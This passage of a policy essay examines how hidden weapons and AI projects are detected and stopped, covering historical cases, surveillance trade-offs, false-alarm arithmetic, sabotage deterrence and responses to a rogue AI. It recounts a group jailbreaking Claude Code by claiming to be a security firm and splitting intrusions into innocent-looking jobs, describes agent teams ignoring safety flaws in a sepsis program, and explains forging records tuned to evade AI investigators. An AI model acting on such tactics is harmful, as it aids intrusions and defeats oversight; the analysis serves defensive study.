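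| Sarin, Aum Shinrikyo | 1993 | A small team in a sect of about 10,000 | Soil tests, late 1994 | 1.5 years |
| Uranium enrichment, Iran | 1985 | A plant at Natanz for about 50,000 centrifuges | An exile group, 2002 | 17 years |

Biopreparat was a network of institutes that made civilian medicines and secretly developed biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had just agreed to ban. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk that was part of the same wider program, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but the dispute lasted until Russia's president admitted it in 1992. Western governments learned how large Biopreparat was when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

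Iraq enriched uranium by a method that its opponents weren't looking for. It used calutrons, a type of electromagnetic machine that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. International inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found nothing missing. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft bombed the main calutron plant without knowing what it was for. After the war, a defector described the programme, and inspectors photographed the machines as Iraqi trucks were taking them away.

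Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, was much smaller and moved faster. It killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, and for months the police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Neighbours of the sect's compound then complained about fumes, and police scientists found traces of sarin production in the soil. The police were about to raid the sect when it attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Aum had also released botulinum toxin and anthrax earlier, but those attacks failed so completely that the authorities learned of them only after the subway attack.

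Iran's enrichment programme stayed hidden for about 17 years, but Iran had been building the plant at Natanz for only about two years when the exile group revealed it. Western intelligence agencies may have known about the site earlier, which would make the time to detection even shorter.

Defectors, exiles or annoyed neighbours played a part in all four discoveries. Satellites and inspections helped confirm what they said, but neither was enough to expose the two enrichment programmes. This reliance on people is worrying if AI lets a project run with far fewer of them.

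### Programmes caught early, and programmes nobody found

Defenders have sometimes been much quicker. In 1974, American officials concluded that South Korea had begun work on a nuclear weapon, and by early 1976 they had pressed it to give up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. In Taiwan, a senior nuclear scientist informed the CIA for years before he left in 1988 and the United States forced the weapons programme to close. The United States, Britain and France announced in 2009 that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, more than two years before it enriched any uranium there. South Korea and Taiwan depended heavily on the United States, which had people in both countries and a say in what they could buy.

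Discovering part of a hidden project doesn't always stop it. A Soviet satellite found South Africa's nuclear test site in 1977, and South Africa abandoned the test. It still built six bombs, which its president confirmed only in 1993, after the country had dismantled them. If he had kept quiet, historians might now count this as a case where satellite detection stopped a weapons programme.

Known cases are a biased sample because any project that has stayed secret is missing. *I'm Sorry Dave (2025)* makes this point about spies inside organisations, arguing that the best may never be found and that organisations mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that there are no spies. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because projects that end early can go unrecorded. An intelligence agency that stops a project in its first month may never tell anyone, and histories of secret weapons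 programmes leave out a group that gives up after one visit from the police.

Suppose 100 secret projects each ran for five years. Half were careless, with a 30% chance of discovery each year, and half were careful, with a 5% chance. After five years, defenders would have found about 42 of the careless projects but only 11 of the careful ones. Someone who studied only the 53 known cases would conclude that about four out of five secret projects are careless.

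Secrecy also has to last only until the project is finished. After the Second World War, *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts, the American government worried about disclosures by journalists and tens of thousands of former Manhattan Project employees, but the project had already produced the bomb.

### What AI does to the odds

If a defender has the same chance *d* of discovering a project in each year, the chance that it stays hidden for *T* years is

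(1 − *d*)*ᵀ*

| Yearly chance of discovery | Hidden for 6 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 30% | 84% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 60% | 63% | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |

The four programmes in the historical table stayed hidden for about 42 years in total, or one discovery every ten or eleven years. That is a yearly chance of discovery of about 9%. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and they leave out projects that were caught early and projects that nobody found. But they give little reason to think 30% is too pessimistic.

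If a hidden project has a 30% chance of being discovered each year, its chance of staying hidden for ten years is 3%. If AI shortens the project to one year, that chance rises to 70%. To offset this, the defender has to discover projects ten times as fast, which means a 26% chance of discovery each month. AI may help by comparing purchase records, building permits and satellite images that no human team has time to read. This would also mean monitoring people who have no part in such projects, and how much monitoring it would require is a separate problem.

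In the earlier timing example, the defender had to find a 24-month project by month 17 to leave time for a response, and a 12-month project by month 5. With a 30% yearly chance of discovery, the longer project has a 60% chance of reaching month 17 unnoticed, and the shorter one has an 86% chance of reaching month 5.

These figures assume that the yearly chance of discovery stays at 30%, but a shorter project may also involve fewer people. Suppose a project has 287 staff, the number of contributors listed for GPT-4, and discovery depends on one of them talking. A 30% yearly chance of discovery means each person has roughly a one-in-800 chance of talking in a year. If AI replaces all but 20 of them, the yearly chance of discovery falls to 2.5%, and the chance that a three-year project stays hidden rises from 34% to 93%.

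The chance that any one person talks also varies greatly between countries. If Biopreparat averaged 15,000 staff over its 15 years, they worked 225,000 person-years before a defector exposed it. Most staff knew only their own part of the program, leaving the Soviet Union was very difficult, and betraying its secrets could mean execution. A company in an open society would struggle to keep a secret that well.

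### Estimates for hidden AI projects

The most detailed published estimates assume a US-China agreement to slow AI development. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement starts. The project's forecasters estimate that a competent effort could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader noted in the comments that the central estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and one of the forecasters replied that this was before allowing for the chance of later detection.

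Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and investigators could trace many of the others through sales records. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The plan leaves 1.5% of chips unfound, which is somewhat more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten, whose million missing chips would be about 5% of the total.

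According to Astral Codex Ten, a secret project using the missing 1.5% of computing power would need more than a decade to develop AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage, mainly because computing power drives research. The AI Futures Project estimates that rapid AI progress would take about six times as long with a tenth of the computing power (80% confidence interval 3.5 to 8 times). If the same relationship holds for even smaller shares, a project with 1.5% would take about 26 times as long, with a range of 10 to 44 times across that interval.

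Long projects are the easiest to detect. If defenders have a 30% chance of discovering a secret project each year, one that takes ten years has only a 3% chance of staying hidden, and chips that wear out are hard to replace in secret. Even at 10% a year, defenders would find it about two times out of three. The forecasters disagreed about how to model secret projects and say they remain very uncertain. One of them told a reader that research methods spread to secret projects but computing power doesn't, so the plan allows more chips but limits progress in methods. The reader then asked what would stop a secret project from reinventing the forbidden methods.

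The estimate is much less reassuring if a project doesn't have to hide its chips. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers an AI company that automates its own research and, within a few months, produces extremely powerful AI. Such a company might want secrecy, for example because it fears that its government would take it over. Its large data centre is already public knowledge, so it only has to hide the purpose of the work. One objection is that training a powerful model might require contact with customers. If it doesn't, and the chance of detection is 30% a year, a six-month project would have an 84% chance of staying hidden. Sensors that monitor how the company uses its chips would be more useful here than satellites.

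The ten-year estimate also does not apply to a minority actor who uses an existing model. People have already downloaded GLM-5.3, for example, and no defender can find every copy. The time available for detection then depends on what else the project needs. Breaking into a network may require only the model, while a probe launch also needs factories, fuel and test sites, which are far harder to hide.

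## How much surveillance would reliable detection require?

Most people who use AI send their requests to a provider's computers, where the provider can look for signs of misuse and close accounts. Restrained models therefore come with a good deal of surveillance. Providers have used it to catch at least one large operation, though only after some damage had been done.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, spending a few minutes for every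 few hours the model worked.

Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the group told it that they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. They also divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate individually, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked. The group's sustained activity exposed it. At its peak, the campaign sent several requests a second, far more than people could have typed. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them, warning victims and sharing information with the authorities.

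By then, a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find a weakness and get in, and two to six hours to copy and sort a database. A detector that triggers only after a long run of suspicious activity will usually be too late to protect the first victims. There were also signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, who could go on spying without Claude.

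A more patient group could have worked slowly or spread its requests over several providers, and Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. Still, this kind of monitoring now catches a lot. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of malware research, links to a September 2026 misuse report from Anthropic with labels for at least 37 groups.

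### What suppliers and banks might notice

An actor that runs downloaded weights on private servers sends no requests to a provider, but it still has to buy things and perhaps hire people. Its bank may use a restrained model to review transfers, its laboratory supplier to process orders, and its landlord's lawyer to draft the lease. If restrained AI does most of the world's office work, many restrained systems will process records of any sizeable project's activities.

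Each of them would see only a fragment, however. In the espionage campaign, all the fragments Claude handled passed through one company, and the pattern still emerged only after sustained activity. The fragments of a hidden project would be spread across a dozen companies that have no reason to compare what they see and often no legal right to share customer records.

An AI system may also notice a problem and leave it to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of copies of the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to prioritize either safety or cost.

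Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did. The gap was 35 or 36 points with two other recent models and five points or less with the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves when working alone, or even from how the same team behaves on another task.

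Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who don't help because others are present. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they were less likely to discover that it would miss dying patients. When they did discover it, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. The table gives averages across the five models.

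| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share of the gain explained by more testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | +13 points, possibly by chance | 74% |
| Team with a written safety document | +15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 points | 76% |
| Team with both a document and a lead | +32 points | 62% |
| Single agent | +24 points | 84% |

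The safety lead was an agent responsible for the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. The document apparently worked by making every agent more cautious about its own part. Reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

These agents were repairing their own product, and none had to report a customer. The experiments also used only Claude models, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly on the news task. But a supplier that divides its sales among an ordering agent, a billing agent and a shipping agent creates much the same conditions. If it wants them to notice a suspicious pattern, it should probably make one agent responsible for reviewing each customer's purchases as a whole, and give that agent someone to alert.

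### Whom may an AI tell?

For now, leading developers don't want their models to contact the authorities on their own initiative. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be right in principle, once Claude has tried everything else. But they ask Claude to rule it out in practice, because they don't yet trust its judgement enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly told models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing.

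This caution makes sense because a model usually sees only one side of a story and can't contact anyone to check it. If models reported people freely, someone could get a rival investigated by giving a chatbot forged invoices.

A restrained system can still refuse to continue and tell the people it works for. That is enough if an honest supplier's AI notices something odd about a customer, but it does little if the employer is running the project. The rules restrict unauthorised reporting, and an employer or a law can authorise it. Banks in most countries already have to report suspicious transactions, so a bank's AI can prepare these reports without breaking any rule. Extending that duty to sellers of DNA, advanced chips or rocket parts would give their AI systems an authorised way to report suspicions.

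### When a provider saw danger and didn't call the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes software that flags worrying conversations and passes them to trained reviewers, who consider the context and the user's earlier behaviour. The most serious cases get a deeper investigation. The company then decides whether to call the police, and does so when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

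In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a user in British Columbia who had described gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities and decided not to, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). OpenAI closed the account, and eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge.

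OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026)). By the end of February, it had changed its rules and said that under the new ones it would have sent the messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026)). A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a date before the company treats a threat as serious.

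British Columbia sued OpenAI in a Californian court in September. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts 38 Tumbler Ridge cases against the company in the same court. The province alleges that reviewers had recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. It relies partly on a 1976 case about a psychotherapist, which led to California's duty to warn the possible victims of a dangerous patient. No court has yet tested the province's allegations or decided whether an AI company has such a duty.

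OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether 200 is a lot. They also don't know how many of the referrals were justified.

The same company reports child sexual exploitation far more often. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for this crime in the first half of 2026. American law requires these reports, and software can recognise known illegal images by their digital fingerprints. Hidden projects have no such fingerprints, and for most of them no law requires a company to report its suspicions.

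A rule limited to "imminent" harm is also a poor fit for projects. It works for threats of violence because the police may still be able to stop a gunman who plans to act tomorrow. But in the earlier example of a 24-month project, a warning is useful only before month 17, when the harm is still more than seven months away. A rule for projects would have to cover preparation, which looks much more like ordinary business.

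Closing an account denies the user a good model, but it also stops the provider from seeing what the user does next. Someone who loses access to ChatGPT can download an open-weight model the same day.

### Surveillance of everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered how far surveillance might have to go if a single person could destroy a city. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventing crimes in advance and at acting together. (*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post, reproduces his definitions.) In one thought experiment, someone discovers an easy way to make a nuclear weapon from materials that anyone can get. If one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, that would be about 8,000 people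 worldwide.

Bostrom's extreme remedy is to watch everybody all the time. Each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in every direction. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts an official to anything suspicious. The official can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

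He calculated that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the world for less than 1% of global output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

Every country would have to take part. A state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would become a refuge for anyone planning an attack. Bostrom therefore thinks that some dangers would require a strong form of global government as well as surveillance. He also doubts that the world could safely wait until the danger was obvious, because the superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and still disarmed only partly.

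Bostrom warns that this system could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views and make people too careful to say anything unusual. A world government might also fall under the control of a harmful ideology, with no other country left to show a better way. He concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis, if true, counts in favour of such powers, and he leaves open whether it outweighs the arguments against them.

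Critics don't always notice this. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* attacks surveillance as a remedy. In the discussion, a reader objected that Bostrom never called it a cure for everything, and the author admitted that some of the wording was sloppy. They still disagree about how much weight to give the dangers of surveillance, which Bostrom deliberately said little about.

Even the freedom tag could miss much of an AI project, because it records what people do, and an unrestrained model can do the work of many people on a server where no one is present. The tag might record its wearer typing instructions for ten minutes and then going to bed. To find out what the model did overnight, the authorities would also have to inspect the computer.

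### Ten projects among ten million organisations

However much a defender can see, it has to pick out a few real projects from a vast number of innocent activities. Suppose ten organisations are running forbidden projects and about ten million are not. A detector that catches 90% of the real projects and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent organisations would raise 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. An investigator who picked an alarm at random would have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a project.

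In general, if there are *n* real projects and *N* innocent organisations, and the detector flags a share *h* of the former and a share *f* of the latter, the share of alarms that are real is

*hn* / (*hn* + *fN*)

Because *N* is a million times larger than *n* here, *f* matters far more than *h*.

| Innocent organisations wrongly flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
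|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 9 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 9 | About 1 in 2 |

A defender that wants at least half its alarms to be real therefore needs an error rate of about one in a million. Few tests of human behaviour come close to that. Bostrom suggested that after an attack had ruined several cities, people might support locking up a hundred innocent suspects for every real plotter. A detector with an error rate of 0.1% would flag more than ten times as many innocent people per plotter.

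The table shows one round of checks, but a defender would have to repeat them, because a project can start at any time and may last only a year. If each monthly check wrongly flagged a new set of organisations, there would be 120,000 false alarms a year. In practice, many of the same unusual organisations would be flagged again, and investigators could skip those they had already cleared. But a careful minority actor might then get itself cleared before starting its project.

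A 90% detection rate is too low if a single success ends the ban, since it gives only a 35% chance of catching all ten projects. To raise that chance to 90%, the defender needs a detection rate of about 99%. Lowering the threshold for suspicion would bring the detection rate closer to 99% but would also create more false alarms.

### What cheap AI investigators change

If human inspectors can visit 100 organisations a week, checking some 10,000 alarms in random order would take about two years, and a real project would wait about a year on average for its visit. This wait comes on top of the detection lag, so it leaves hardly any time to stop a 24-month project and makes it impossible to stop most 12-month ones.

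AI investigators could greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose an AI can go through a flagged organisation's records for $100, clears 99% of the innocent ones and recognises 90% of the real projects. Checking every flagged organisation would cost about $1 million and cut the false alarms from 10,000 to 100, while keeping about 8 of the 9 real projects. The inspectors could visit the remaining 108 or so organisations in just over a week. At $100 each, a defender could also examine all ten million organisations in depth for $1 billion, without using a crude detector first.

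But the AI would wrongly clear some real projects. With both stages, each project has an 81% chance of detection, and the chance of catching all ten falls from 35% to 12%. A defender trying to prevent an irreversible step should therefore let its AI clear only the most obviously innocent cases, and make more visits.

The AI may also repeat the first detector's mistakes. A small firm might buy specialised laboratory equipment, use a lot of power at night and say almost nothing about its work because it is developing a drug and hiding it from competitors. If the records don't include that explanation, a second AI that reads them will be just as suspicious as the first. If a tenth of the false alarms are like this, about 1,000 innocent organisations will remain on the list, however many times AI systems reread their files.

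Independent evidence would help more. If two tests each wrongly flag one innocent organisation in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will flag only one in a million. Comparing chip purchases with power use and satellite images would help for this reason. But the errors are seldom independent, since an innocent firm with unusually many chips will also use unusually large amounts of power.

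A minority actor can deliberately make detection harder by forging records. An unrestrained model can write years of convincing emails and invoices for a company that makes nothing. If the investigators use a well-known model, the actor can run the forged records through the same model and revise them until it no longer flags them. The actor would find it much harder to falsify a supplier's records or change what a neighbour remembers.

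Cheap investigation also makes surveillance much more intrusive. To clear 10,000 innocent organisations, the AI has to read their contracts, bank statements and perhaps their private messages. People used to be safe from such scrutiny partly because no government could afford enough investigators.

### Who controls the system?

An AI that searches for hidden weapons laboratories could search for hidden printing presses after a small change to its instructions. Dissidents, journalists and opposition parties also keep secrets and move money quietly, so a detector may flag them even if nobody intended it to. A government that wanted to suppress them could claim to be looking for bioweapons.

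The people who run the surveillance system could also start the kind of project it was built to detect. They would know who suspected them and could clear their own projects. Anyone planning to build up power secretly would therefore have good reason to take over the system first.

Watching everyone could make some projects harder to find. Secret weapons programmes have often come to light because someone talked, and people are more likely to talk if it is safe. The Soviet Union watched its citizens more closely than most states, but its surveillance served the people running Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme. Living under constant suspicion may also radicalise some people who would otherwise never have considered an attack.

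One response is to limit what the watchers learn. Bostrom's system blurs intimate images automatically and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Cryptography can go further. It lets a bank and a chip seller check whether any customer appears on both of their lists of unusual transactions, without showing each other the rest of the lists. An AI inspector could also read a company's files on the company's own computers, report only whether it found a forbidden project, and then delete what it had read, which a human inspector can't do.

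In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd suggests that a loose coalition of advanced AI systems and their owners could prevent dangerous AI from spreading by watching everyone in the world. A publicly encrypted system of the kind Steve Omohundro has proposed might preserve privacy, but Herd isn't sure such a system is possible. Without it, he thinks the outcome would not be nice.

Such techniques protect the privacy of innocent organisations that raise no alarm, but the thousands wrongly flagged would still lose theirs when inspectors arrived. Encryption also doesn't restrict what the system searches for, so an encrypted search for members of a banned party would still find them. An independent body would have to approve every change to the search, and the public would need a way to check that the approved search is the one running.

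### Watching only scarce inputs

A defender can reduce false alarms and intrusion by monitoring fewer organisations. Suppose every project needs something that only 10,000 organisations in the world buy, such as a large number of advanced chips or parts for a rocket engine. If the defender monitors only those buyers, the same detector, with its 0.1% error rate, raises about 10 false alarms and 9 true ones. Monitoring a thousandth as many organisations reduces false alarms as much as making the detector a thousand times more accurate.

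Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a narrower option for dangers that depend on special materials. Governments could track key materials and equipment, monitor laboratories and require sellers to find out more about their customers. A seller's restrained AI could do much of this work, since it already processes the orders.

This works only for projects that need the scarce input. If four of the ten can do without it, the detector catches about five of the other six and cannot find those four. Inputs also don't always stay scarce. As chips become more efficient and older ones reach the second-hand market, a million organisations may be able to buy the computing power that only 10,000 can buy today. The defender would then face 1,000 false alarms again.

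The amount of surveillance needed to enforce a restraint therefore depends mostly on what it forbids. To enforce a ban on launching self-copying probes, a defender could watch rocket makers, launch sites and the factories that supply them, which most people would hardly notice. To enforce a ban on training very powerful models, it would have to track large numbers of chips and inspect the places that use them. But to stop every attempt at hacking with a downloaded model, it would have to look inside every computer that can run one. Hardening takes far fewer resources in that case and doesn't require looking inside other people's computers. Pathogens remain the hardest case because hardening against them is slow and a project may need only a small laboratory.

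## Once a project is found, can it be stopped?

A defender that knows about a project may still be unable to stop it. In 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later despite negotiations with five other countries. Japanese police, by contrast, arrested the leader of Aum Shinrikyo within two months of raiding the sect's compound. Governments knew plenty about North Korea, but unlike the sect, it had an army.

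### From arrest to air strikes

A defender can stop people and machines, but an actor that loses its copy of an open-weight model can download another. After an intervention, the actor therefore has to replace only what it lost besides the model. Replacing eight H100 chips costs about $240,000, while replacing 100,000 costs $3 billion and probably requires a new building. Seizing hardware does the most harm to large projects, while small ones depend more on a few skilled people.

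| Means | Individual | Company | Weak state | Nuclear-armed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest and seizure | Works if the local police cooperate | Works if the local police cooperate | Reaches only its agents abroad | Reaches only its agents abroad |
| Cutting off chips, power and money | Little effect on a few servers | Strong effect | Strong but slow | Slows growth |
| Disabling systems remotely | Works if the servers are online | Works until the company restores its backups | Causes delay | Causes delay, may bring retaliation |
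| Sabotage | Seldom needed | Seldom needed | Causes delay | Causes delay, may bring retaliation |
| Military attack | Out of proportion | Conceivable if a state shelters the company | Destroys known sites | May start a nuclear war |

Arrest and seizure are the most precise of these, and a court can release someone the police arrested by mistake. They depend on the law and on the state that controls the territory. They can also alert the rest of a project. If a group keeps hardware at three sites and the police raid the two they know about, the people at the third will move.

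Cutting off a project's supplies doesn't require violence, but it often hurts bystanders, such as the other customers of a shared data centre. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a powerful state could cut a rival off from the most advanced chips for months, perhaps years, because so few suppliers make them and their production is easily disrupted. A blockade stops an actor from growing, but the actor can keep using the chips it already has.

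Breaking into a project's computers can be quicker, but the damage may not last. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from a research institute that favours forestalling advanced AI altogether, points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training. They would probably notice interference and restore the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. It also spread to many computers that had nothing to do with Iran's programme.

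Sabotage can also be physical or political. A supplier might deliver faulty parts. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that some states will use information operations to stir up local resentment of data centres and of the power and water projects they need.

The defender mostly gains time. If each act of sabotage destroys three months of work and the defender can carry out one every six months, the project advances at half its normal pace. To stop it, the defender has to destroy work as fast as the project produces it.

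Delaying a project can still give the defender enough time to stop it. In the earlier timing example where AI sped up only the project and its detection, the defender was 2.5 months too late. If a quick covert attack had delayed the project by three months, the same slow response would have arrived half a month early.

A military attack can destroy a site that the defender has no other way to reach. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But bombs destroy only the sites the defender knows about, and the people running the surviving projects learn to hide them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and about a year later Iraq began the enrichment programme that stayed hidden for nine years. An attack on a nuclear-armed state could easily cause a worse disaster than the one it was meant to prevent.

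### Threatening sabotage in advance

Ideally, the threat of sabotage would keep the project from starting. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will make this threat against any rival that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence, because no great power would wait for the rival to succeed. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

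A state would begin by spying on the project and sabotaging it covertly. If the rival carried on, the state would move to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres and power plants, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down.

The argument assumes that states can see one another's projects in time, can damage them, and will believe one another's threats. Hendrycks and Khoja think these assumptions are realistic because frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They also describe security at most labs as remarkably lax. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money away from the race.

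However, seeing a data centre is easier than knowing what its chips are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal allows. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry it out.

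It isn't obvious what should trigger an attack either. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since nobody can mistake a nuclear strike for something else. AI systems take over research gradually, and no single step may seem worth a war. Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. MIRI thinks this red line comes very late, because such a fleet might produce something decisive before anyone could react.

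Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, months to years pass between fully automated research and superintelligence. They add that a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test that threshold.

A threat to destroy the project might also be too mild. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it, so it might as well carry on. Let *V* be what the state would gain by succeeding, *q* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *P* any further penalty it suffers when that happens. Leaving aside the cost of the work, the threat deters the state only if

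*qP* > (1 − *q*)*V*

To deter a project when sabotage is 90% certain to succeed, the extra penalty has to be worth at least a ninth of the prize. If sabotage is 50% certain, the penalty has to be worth as much as the prize, and when the prize is world dominance, that probably means war. MIRI expects sabotage to fall well short of certainty. In a small number of war games, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both down but stopped neither. If sabotage is that unreliable, states would have to threaten targets outside AI, with a much higher risk of escalation.

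Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state may continue. They argue that the threat would still slow the state down by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and that the state would reveal its intentions by refusing every demand for transparency. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to gain time, but it is less reassuring about the later stages. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that once a project is safe from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles remains.

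*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff in a mathematical model. In the nuclear case, a first strike pays only if the gain is larger than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the loss from the attempt itself. Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. A strike with a 90% chance of disarming the enemy is worthwhile if the gain exceeds about 12, but with a 10% chance, the gain has to exceed 910. Missiles that survive a first strike therefore help to keep the peace. In the model's AI race, the loser has nothing left to retaliate with, so the threat of retaliation is no longer a reason to wait.

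Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such comparisons that MAIM relies on stopping a rival before it succeeds, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, rather than on retaliation. That answers the formal objection, but success then depends on states acting early enough, using intelligence that may be wrong.

Most of this debate is about the United States and China. A small hidden group is less able to retaliate than either country, so a defender that finds one can sabotage it more safely. But the threat of sabotage is less effective before the group is found. If the group expects a 90% chance of staying hidden, *q* is at most 10%, and the penalty must be at least nine times the prize to deter it. Threats may have no effect on an AI that nobody controls. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that sanctions, legal liability or even force would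 work once such a system had secured its own computing power and energy.

### If the AI has already spread

Raiding a single site would not stop an AI that has copied itself around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three extreme responses for RAND, an American research organisation. Each might work worldwide, and the United States could conceivably attempt it alone at short notice.

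Nuclear explosions in space create electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, so computers in data centres might survive while the power grid failed, which could harm people more than the AI. The explosions would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with a strike of their own.

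Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. It would also disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces. The internet has no central switch, and a shutdown would need the cooperation of many organisations in other countries. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

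Vermeer is slightly more hopeful about using AI against AI, though this is also the most speculative option. One type of program would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. To win, the hunter might need as much independence as its opponent, and people could then lose control of it as well. But a rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices, while the hunter could use whole data centres. A majority's larger stock of chips would help directly in this contest.

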